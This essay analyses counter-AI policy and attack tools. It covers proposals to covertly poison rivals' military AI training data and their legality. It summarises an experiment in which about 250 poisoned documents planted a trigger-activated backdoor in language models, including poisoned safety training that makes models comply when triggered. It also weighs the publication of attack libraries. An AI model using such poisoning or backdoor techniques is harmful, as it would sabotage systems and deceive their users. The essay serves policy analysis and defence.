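Congress used the term "counter-artificial intelligence" for a set of "techniques or procedures" in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025. The term appears in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*, an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI laws. The center is part of the National Security Agency. The next year's act told the NSA's director to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by other countries, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security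 guidance")* (2025). The NSA also collects foreign intelligence and may classify what it writes, so outsiders might never learn if it used the same knowledge against foreign models.

Cyber Command's plans are mostly about using AI. Congress ordered it to work with DARPA and other defense bodies on a five-year plan for adopting AI quickly, according to DefenseScoop's *Cybercom establishes AI task force*. The resulting roadmap lists more than 100 activities. Its stated aims are to "improve analytic capabilities, scale operations, and enhance adversary disruption", according to U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM Unveils AI Roadmap for Cyber Operations* (2024). "Adversary disruption" could include attacks on foreign models, but in a plan for bringing AI into cyber operations it more naturally means using AI to disrupt opponents of any kind.

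The command's first AI officer, Novotny, was more aggressive in April 2026, when he said that the military's purpose is partly "to be less secure and a little bit more dangerous" (Axios, *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, 2026). He was talking about the risks of military missions, in a discussion of how the command itself uses AI. He also said that its operators should be able to switch between models, even ones developed outside the United States, which would give the command a practical reason to worry about the hidden trojans that TrojAI studied.

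That same month, Sutton (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee that hackers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using AI in their operations. Sutton called for giving AI tools to American "cyber warriors" and for securing American models. Disrupting those hackers would count as stopping an enemy's use of AI, but it might not involve attacking a model.

None of this wording announces a plan to attack foreign models, though any such plan would probably be secret.

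### How allies see the problem

Allied studies tend to treat these attacks as a danger to their own side. For *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, Kunertova (2026) worked with the office of NATO's chief scientist to examine how adversaries might counter the alliance's AI. Adversaries could steal a model's weights, poison its training data, deceive its sensors, or destroy the computers and cables it depends on. The study concludes that interference matters more once commanders rely on military AI, although the technology isn't vulnerable in fundamentally new ways.

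Participants in a workshop for the study considered how NATO should respond to a mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by physical strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons. Most of these responses would stop or limit the enemy's use of AI without altering its training data. Poisoning that data would help little by then, since NATO would have had to do it before the enemy trained the model.

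Kunertova also recommends that NATO hide the details of its sensitive AI from adversaries. That advice is hard to reconcile with publishing HEART, the Pentagon testers' library of attacks.

Britain's Foreign Office commissioned a study of how attacks on military AI could affect trust and escalation between states. RAND Europe (2026) published it on September 29, with recommendations for making such attacks less likely and less harmful worldwide. In Israel, the research institute INSS (2026) published a long memorandum on data poisoning, calling it "a major strategic vulnerability". Neither the study nor the memorandum proposes attacking anyone.

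### The case for covert poisoning

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Aaron Conti, an Army major and military lawyer, argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the data that rivals such as China and Russia use to train military AI. An enemy drone might then fail to recognize American vehicles. Conti was a graduate student when he wrote the piece, and it gives his personal opinion.

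Conti thinks recruiting an engineer who works on the enemy's system is the method most likely to succeed, but also the most difficult and dangerous. A saboteur might also gain access through a foreign laboratory, a university, a military contractor or a shared dataset. The saboteur could introduce many small errors over a long period or plant a trojan.

A recruited insider would solve the access problem, but Conti's evidence that the United States could find such people is weak. He points out that more than 90 percent of Chinese AI doctoral students who come to the United States stay after graduating. But those who stay are not working in Chinese military laboratories, so the figure suggests that few of these students could do the job.

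Conti would run the operation as a covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which covers attempts to influence conditions abroad without acknowledging the government's role. The president has to issue a formal finding, and the government has to notify Congress. An intelligence agency would lead, and the Pentagon would supply technical support, including expertise in exploiting AI. People who had learned to build trojaned models for defensive tests would be obvious candidates for that work, and their skills would then spill over from defense to offense. Conti doesn't mention such people, so this is an inference from his plan.

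The legal argument depends partly on a Pentagon intelligence manual that, as Conti acknowledges, doesn't define specific cyber techniques. He therefore infers permission from general rules, and nothing in the article shows that the government agrees.

### Would it be legal internationally?

In a 2024 book chapter, American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen had already considered how international law would treat poisoning the data behind China's AI research. In *Attacking Big Data*, a summary of the chapter published by the Lieber Institute, they say they are "not advocating for such actions".

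They begin with the United Nations Charter, which prohibits the use of force except with consent, with the Security Council's authorization, or in self-defense. China's development of AI is very unlikely to count as an armed attack, so the United States couldn't claim self-defense. But in their view it wouldn't need to, because poisoning data would probably not amount to force.

A second rule bars states from intervening in each other's affairs. An operation violates it only if it coerces a state on a matter that the state is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen think the attacker's intention matters more than whether the data is public or private. Poisoning data to dictate China's policy might be coercion, but a narrower operation that only slowed its research might not be. They conclude that international law doesn't rule out every such operation.

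One of their historical examples shows how hard it is to limit the effects of sabotage. They say the United States supplied the Soviet Union with sabotaged software in the early 1980s, which eventually led to a major pipeline disaster. A poisoned targeting model could also cause physical destruction long after the saboteur lost control of it, and lawyers might then judge the operation differently. Corn and Jensen accept that cyber sabotage can sometimes amount to force.

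### Practical objections

Conti acknowledges that his proposal's effect is uncertain. He rejects the claim that poisoning will "ensure misidentification" and says only that it may make errors more likely. He also expects China and Russia to defend themselves by checking where their data comes from, looking for anomalies and training their models to resist attacks. This is an American officer's account, so it is poor evidence of what either country does.

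He hopes that a rival that distrusts its AI will return to slower human decisions. This benefit conflicts with the need for secrecy, because the rival will keep trusting its model unless it suspects sabotage, and if it does, it can retrain the model on cleaner data. The attacker may also have no way to find out whether the rival still trusts the model or has retrained it.

A damaged model can harm civilians if the enemy keeps using it. A drone poisoned to confuse American trucks with civilian buses may spare some trucks but also attack some buses. Conti proposes making the errors occur only in clearly defined military situations. A narrow trigger would be safer for civilians, but it would protect only forces that could produce it when needed. Conti also warns that the other side could blame the United States for civilian deaths if it found evidence of tampering.

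Data poisoning can also spread through shared data. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* explains that militaries have an incentive to combine their own intelligence with commercial and public information, because decision-support AI generally works better with more data. Someone who corrupts a public source to mislead a military system could therefore also harm civilians or cause economic losses. INSS calls supply chains a "one-to-many risk" for a similar reason.

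Mistakes by these systems can be dangerous even when nobody has tampered with the data. Homeland Security Newswire reports that US forces nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Kunertova writes that operators may have trouble telling interference from an ordinary failure. A government could therefore miss an attack, or blame a rival for a mistake made by the government's own software.

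The United States would be exposed to retaliation because, as Conti says, its military relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. The Army's software chief warned that an adversary might poison its training data, according to Breaking Defense (2024). The Pentagon now also offers its staff commercial language models through GenAI.mil, as ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reports.

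The same article describes an apparent attempt by Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites and social media accounts, to get such models to repeat Russian propaganda by publishing it online. Researchers later found popular chatbots citing sites linked to the network. These citations don't prove that the text affected the models' training, since a chatbot can also find a page by searching the web. Publishing propaganda for this purpose doesn't require an attack library either.

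### How many documents plant a trojan?

Whether an outsider could poison a large language model depends partly on how much text they have to supply. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the largest experiment of its kind at the time. The team came mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute (a British research center) and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

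They trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per parameter, so larger models received more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger word, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared, because this behavior is harmless and easy to measure.

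The measure was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. For a text of $n$ tokens to which a model assigns probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, it is usually defined as

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right).$$

If every token had a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. Souly and colleagues compared the models' output with and without the trigger on 300 samples, and counted an increase in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack. The average increase was above 200 for every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

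Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so it is easy to work out how many documents that share would require:

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Documents in 0.1% of the text | Documents that were enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 250 |
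| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 23,800 | 250 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,300 | 250 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 154,800 | 250 |

For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the training text.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in other tests. In one, poisoned examples made a model switch from English to German. In another, the team poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so that the model complied when it saw the trigger. This worked on an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attacker needs access to a developer's own training examples. Souly and colleagues say that researchers have studied whether this is feasible less than they have studied whether attackers can poison public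 web pages.

In the study, trojans planted during initial training did not survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and more training on clean text weakened the German trojan. The study therefore doesn't show that 250 web pages can sabotage a finished chatbot, though the question is open because other researchers have seen some trojans survive. Anthropic also says that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behavior, and that earlier research found it harder to plant trojans that insert flaws into code or bypass safety rules. ExecutiveGov's claim that 250 documents can compromise "an LLM of any size" goes well beyond the evidence.

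Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting poisoned pages into the training data, not producing enough of them. An attacker who can guarantee that one page gets in could simply make that page longer. The developer can also inspect the data afterward. Earlier work cited by Souly and colleagues estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the text in Wikipedia. An attacker has far fewer opportunities to tamper with a military's private collection of drone pictures, and Souly and colleagues did not test vision models.

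The result therefore makes one step of Conti's proposal look easier, but an attacker would still need access. It also makes the risk of spread more serious. If a few hundred public documents could reach a Chinese model, American developers might collect the same documents, and their models could learn the same trojan.

### Whether these documents draw on GARD or TrojAI

| Document | Main concern | Link to GARD or TrojAI |
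|---|---|---|
| Conti | Attacking enemy models | Names neither |
| Corn and Jensen | Whether such attacks are legal | Names neither |
| The Cipher Brief | Protecting one's own AI | Names neither |
| Souly and colleagues | How much poison a model needs | Names neither, but cites PICCOLO |
| Anthropic | The same experiment | Names neither |
| Defense acts for 2025 and 2026, in AGORA | Protecting American AI | None established |
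| U.S. Cyber Command | Using AI in cyber operations | None established |
| Sutton | Using AI and protecting it | None established |
| Kunertova | Protecting NATO's AI | None established |
| RAND Europe | Reducing attacks on military AI | None established |
| INSS | Protection against poisoning | None established |

The only connection in the table is PICCOLO, a scanner that did well in TrojAI's language rounds. Souly and colleagues mention it as a way to detect trojans, so TrojAI's influence here is defensive.

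Lawyers writing about policy have little reason to cite software, so the lack of citations doesn't show which tools an operator would choose. But it suggests that people could think of attacking a rival's training data without knowing about either program. Conti lists clean-label attacks, which predate GARD, among the methods that could disrupt enemy AI, but doesn't say where he learned of them.

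## The dispute over publishing attack tools

GARD and TrojAI could help attackers mainly because both programs published so much of their work. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, defended this policy by comparing it with cryptography. In DARPA's 2021 announcement of the tools, he said cryptographers' technology had improved because they were open to "letting people take a run at things".

He gave more reasons in the Open Source Initiative's 2023 podcast *How to secure AI systems*. Developers everywhere use each other's software, so secure American software is of little use if it has to work with insecure foreign software. An enemy could also paralyze a city by making privately owned self-driving cars crash, so DARPA wanted to protect civilian systems as well as military ones. If most developers used ART, a new defense could reach them quickly because it would fit the software they already had.

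### How well the comparison with cryptography works

Cryptographers benefited from attacking ciphers in public. In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard, which scrambles a message with a 56-bit secret key. Critics said the key was too short, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proved it by building a machine that found a key in less than three days. NIST was already holding a public competition for a replacement, in which rival designers tried to break each other's ciphers. It adopted the winner as the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001.

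The new cipher's shortest key has 128 bits. An $n$-bit key has $2^n$ possible values, so going from 56 to 128 bits multiplies the work of trying them all by $2^{72}$, or about $4.7\times10^{21}$. A machine that could try every 56-bit key in one day would need about $1.3\times10^{19}$ years to try every 128-bit key. An attacker could still break the cipher by finding a shortcut, but researchers have searched publicly for more than two decades without finding a practical one.

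AI developers have nothing comparable to switch to. Draper said in the podcast that he would like a measure of security like key length, but that "the practice is ahead of the theory". He didn't expect anyone to find a permanent defense. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses against adversarial examples that later researchers broke. Some methods have mathematical guarantees, but these usually cover only a narrow kind of change, such as a tiny adjustment to each pixel, and not a printed patch. Reese and colleagues consider the complete removal of trojans an unsolved problem.

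A published attack on AI may therefore stay useful for years, whereas one on a cipher helps attackers only until users move to a better cipher. Draper's history of the field suggests how quickly attackers can start using published attacks. He dated the first academic papers to about 2015 and said that by 2017 malware makers had fooled a commercial detector that relied on AI. These dates are shaky, because he gave no source for the malware case and the earliest papers are older than he said.

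Publication can still help defenders when there is no fix. Developers might have relied on those thirty defenses if nobody had published the flaws in them, and an enemy who had found the flaws privately would have kept quiet. An owner who knows that a model is easy to fool can keep it out of safety-critical work. Draper wanted testers to use Armory for such decisions.

### Three questions about a publication

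Shevlane and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019), offer a more general way to judge whether publishing a result helps attackers or defenders more. They were concerned with people who misuse AI, not with attacks on AI, but their main questions apply to both:

- Would attackers have had the knowledge anyway, from their own work or another source?
- Can defenders act on it? They need an adequate defense and a practical way to install it.
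- How well can each side understand the result and put it to use?

They warn AI researchers against adopting the conclusions of computer security, where disclosing a flaw often favors defenders. They also list cryptography among the more secretive fields. Draper's comparison fits academic cryptography better than government cryptography, since intelligence agencies have long kept their codebreaking methods secret.

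Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who are skilled enough to use a result but not to produce it themselves. Publication helps these attackers most. A major power's laboratories could probably develop attacks on military AI without published research, and a militia without programmers could not use the research. A smaller country's army or a workshop that builds drones could be in the zone.

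The case for publication differs for three kinds of output. The first is a library of published attacks, such as ART. Attackers could have found the methods in the original papers, so the library mostly saves them programming. Defenders can respond only in part, by using the library to compare defenses and train their models on attacked inputs. But they can use it more fully than an enemy can, because they have the model and the enemy usually has to guess its details. This favors publication, though less strongly if the library also includes attacks designed to work without access to the model.

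Trigger inversion, the search for an input pattern that forces a wrong answer, favors defenders more clearly. It requires a copy of the model, which a buyer always has and an enemy rarely does. A buyer who finds a planted trojan can also reject the model, which solves the problem completely if another supplier is available. Defenders benefit less with natural trojans, because a replacement trained on similar data may have the same weakness. An enemy who has captured the model could then use the published search method instead of having to invent one.

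A physical patch tested in the field is the most dangerous of the three to publish. If a team published a printable pattern that stops a certain army vehicle, along with the distances at which it worked, anyone with a large printer could use it. Few attackers could have learned this on their own, since they would have needed the vehicle and somewhere to test the pattern. The army would have to collect new pictures, retrain the model, test it and update every vehicle, and the attacker could meanwhile compute another pattern.

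Neither GARD nor TrojAI is known to have published a result of this kind. APRICOT's patches came with field results, but they attacked public models and imitated everyday objects. SABER will probably produce such results, and DARPA restricts their publication. That restriction makes sense by Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, but if a commercial truck uses the same driving software as the army vehicle, its owner may never hear about the flaw.

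### What happened with break-in tools

People in computer security have argued about publishing attack tools for decades, because companies hire testers to break into their networks with the same tools that criminals use. Metasploit is a free, open-source collection of ready-made attacks on known software flaws. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product from Fortra, is used mainly after a break-in. Its Beacon program runs on the compromised computer and carries out the tester's commands.

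Defenders commonly use attack tools, but the benefit is hard to measure. According to Dark Reading's *Cobalt Strike Becomes a Preferred Hacking Tool by Cybercrime, APT Groups* (2021), security teams need Metasploit to test their networks but also fear that criminals will use it against them. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) recommends regular red-team tests that imitate the latest attacks, and advises organizations to time how long their staff take to notice. Neither source estimates how many break-ins such tests have prevented.

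Security companies have counted criminal use much more carefully:

- Sophos' *How I learned to stop worrying and love grey hat tools* reports parts of Metasploit in 73 percent of the incidents in 2019 in which the company detected and stopped tools of this type.
- CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals are deploying legit security tools far more than before, researchers conclude* (2021) cites the security company Proofpoint, which saw Cobalt Strike attacks rise by 161 percent from 2019 to 2020.
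- Microsoft says that the criminals who attacked Ireland's health service in 2021 used an unauthorized copy of Cobalt Strike. They took over more than 80 percent of its computer system. In a two-year period, criminals used such copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices.

These companies sell protection and count only what they see, so their figures are not estimates of all crime. The figures do show that attackers use a convenient tool on a large scale even when its makers intended it for testing.

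State-backed hackers use public tools too. Trend Micro's *From Defense to Offense* reports that APT41, a group linked to the Chinese state, used a red-team tool that sends its commands through Google Sheets and Google Drive. Such groups can write their own software, but a common tool helps hide who is using it. Dark Reading's *Cobalt Strike & Metasploit Tools Were Attacker Favorites in 2020* explains that skilled attackers can hide among a company's own security tests, while less skilled ones gain abilities they would otherwise lack. A well-funded state laboratory might choose ART for the anonymity, even if the library saved it little work.

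The authorities have had some success against Cobalt Strike. In one week of June 2024, police flagged 690 internet addresses linked to unlicensed copies, and service providers took down 593 of them, according to Fortra's *Europol Coordinates Global Action Against Criminal Abuse of Cobalt Strike* (2024). The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* reports that, by Fortra's own count, unauthorized copies fell by 80 percent in two years. Cobalt Strike's Beacon was the malicious program Mandiant saw most often for five years in a row, but it dropped to fourth in 2025. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) still places Cobalt Strike in the top ten and links it to a campaign that exploited thirteen different software flaws.

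A tool's publication is poor evidence that attackers use it. When a version of Brute Ratel, another commercial attack tool, leaked, many people expected criminals to adopt it as the successor to Cobalt Strike, but Gallagher reports in *The Phantom Menace* that criminal use faded after an initial flurry. No figures comparable to those for Cobalt Strike have come to light for ART.

Like these tools, ART replaces many scattered pieces of code with one maintained package, but it is less useful to an attacker for several reasons. Recorded Future saw attackers exploit 215 software flaws in the first half of 2026, and 142 of them could be reached over a network without logging in. A drone's vision model is rarely that exposed. A hacker also knows at once whether a break-in has worked, while someone who puts a printed patch on a truck may never find out whether it fooled the model. Finally, criminals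 can make good money from ransomware, but few have a reason to fool a tank detector.

Other differences make ART harder to control. A software company can usually repair a flaw once it knows about it, but there is no complete repair for adversarial examples. Cobalt Strike requires a license, and Beacon communicates with servers that police can find. ART is free to copy and can compute an adversarial patch on a computer with no internet connection, so police would have no server to take down.

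### Is the spillover negligible, real or acceptable?

People who consider the spillover negligible can argue not only that the knowledge was already public, but also that ready-made attacks are the easy part. Carlini and colleagues provide some evidence for the second argument. Their study tested whether AI agents could break published defenses without help. The agent had to get the defended model running, find a way to compute gradients through it, try the fast gradient sign method, and then repeat that step many times. An attack counted as a success if it cut the model's accuracy to less than half.

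Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the language models in the test, tried to break 51 real defenses. It got 31 of them running and computed gradients for 22, but its single-step attack worked on only 13 and its repeated attack on 11. So 29 of its 40 failures came before the attack steps. ART supplies those two steps but helps less with adapting an attack to an unfamiliar system, which someone still has to do. An enemy also has to obtain the system and get the altered input to it, which the test did not cover.

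The best reply is that published research is often unusable. Carlini and colleagues found 211 papers that described a suitable defense and came with code, but they could get the code from only 46 to work. Most of the rest still didn't work after a few hours of effort, usually because the code relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. Attack code probably has the same problems, which a maintained library spares its users. If ART gave attackers nothing because everything in it was public, as the skeptics argue, then it gave defenders nothing new either, apart from the same convenience.

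Those who consider the spillover real emphasize the convenience of published tools. Trend Micro says that red-team tools save attackers time and resources, though it makes this claim in general terms and doesn't measure the savings. They also point to the people the programs trained. The testers who built TrojAI's models, for example, would keep their skills if they moved to an agency that attacks foreign systems.

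There is little public evidence about the people involved. The most interesting concerns Nathaniel Bastian, SABER's program manager, who in 2020 belonged to a working group on attacks against AI with members from the Army and the National Security Agency. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse et al., 2020), which he co-wrote for the group, named GARD and TrojAI as successes and said that DARPA and IARPA were leading the way. He therefore knew of both programs five years before SABER, but the paper is about defense and doesn't show that he took any method from either program.

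A human-made attack library may also save an attacker less work than it did in 2019 if an agent can write an attack for a few dollars, although the agent may well use the library too. The agents' attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of 24 simplified defenses from a Google self-study course, apparently the same collection of broken defenses that GARD distributed. It did much worse on the real defenses, breaking 13 percent by one count in the paper and 17 percent by another. No model broke any of the 16 defenses that used an old version of TensorFlow, a common machine learning framework. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

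A third position is that publishing attack tools helps attackers somewhat but helps defenders more. The strongest argument for it is that a public library can improve every hospital scanner, car and drone whose developers use it, while only a few organizations both want to attack a military model and have the access to do so. Most of those developers would never assemble a set of attacks themselves. Draper also argued, on political grounds, that an open society does well when individuals have power, whereas some other countries prefer central control.

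However, nobody seems to have measured the benefit. Draper could say how developers might use ART, but not how many attacks it had prevented. Shipp and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers had not studied enough which defenses address which risks, so a tester who found a weakness might not know what to do about it. The defenders who benefit also include rivals, such as Chinese developers of ship-recognition software. An American planner might see that as a drawback, although DARPA described the library as a resource for everyone.

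The argument that publication helps defenders more than attackers is convincing for general methods, because owners have access to their models and most attackers don't. It fails for attacks that have been field-tested against a particular vehicle. Publication probably helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to use published tools but not to develop their own, and it probably helps major powers least.

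### Telling the owner first

Software researchers compromise between publishing a flaw at once and hiding it by reporting it privately to the maker and publishing it after a repair. This now works on a large scale. Recorded Future reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview in one version of its Firefox browser, compared with 22 after tests with an earlier model. Timing still matters, because attackers exploited 81 of the 215 flaws in Recorded Future's count before the flaws became public or within a week afterward.

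The system for reporting AI flaws is much less developed. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. They found that many researchers didn't know where to send a report, and that only three of the systems let them remain anonymous. One system asked for 7 pieces of information and another for 53, and many didn't ask for details that a developer needs to reproduce the problem, such as the model version. Recipients also rarely passed reports on, even though a single flaw can affect models from several companies.

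Longpre and colleagues built a common form that sends one report to several developers and databases, if the researcher agrees. MITRE and CERT (a security group at the Software Engineering Institute), which had helped with GARD and TrojAI, also helped design the form. It is meant for general-purpose AI such as chatbots, but it could also be used to report a trojan in a popular public model, since the hosting site could remove the model. It would be less useful for a general method such as gradient matching, because a researcher would have to notify nearly everyone who trains image classifiers, and none of them would have a complete fix to install.
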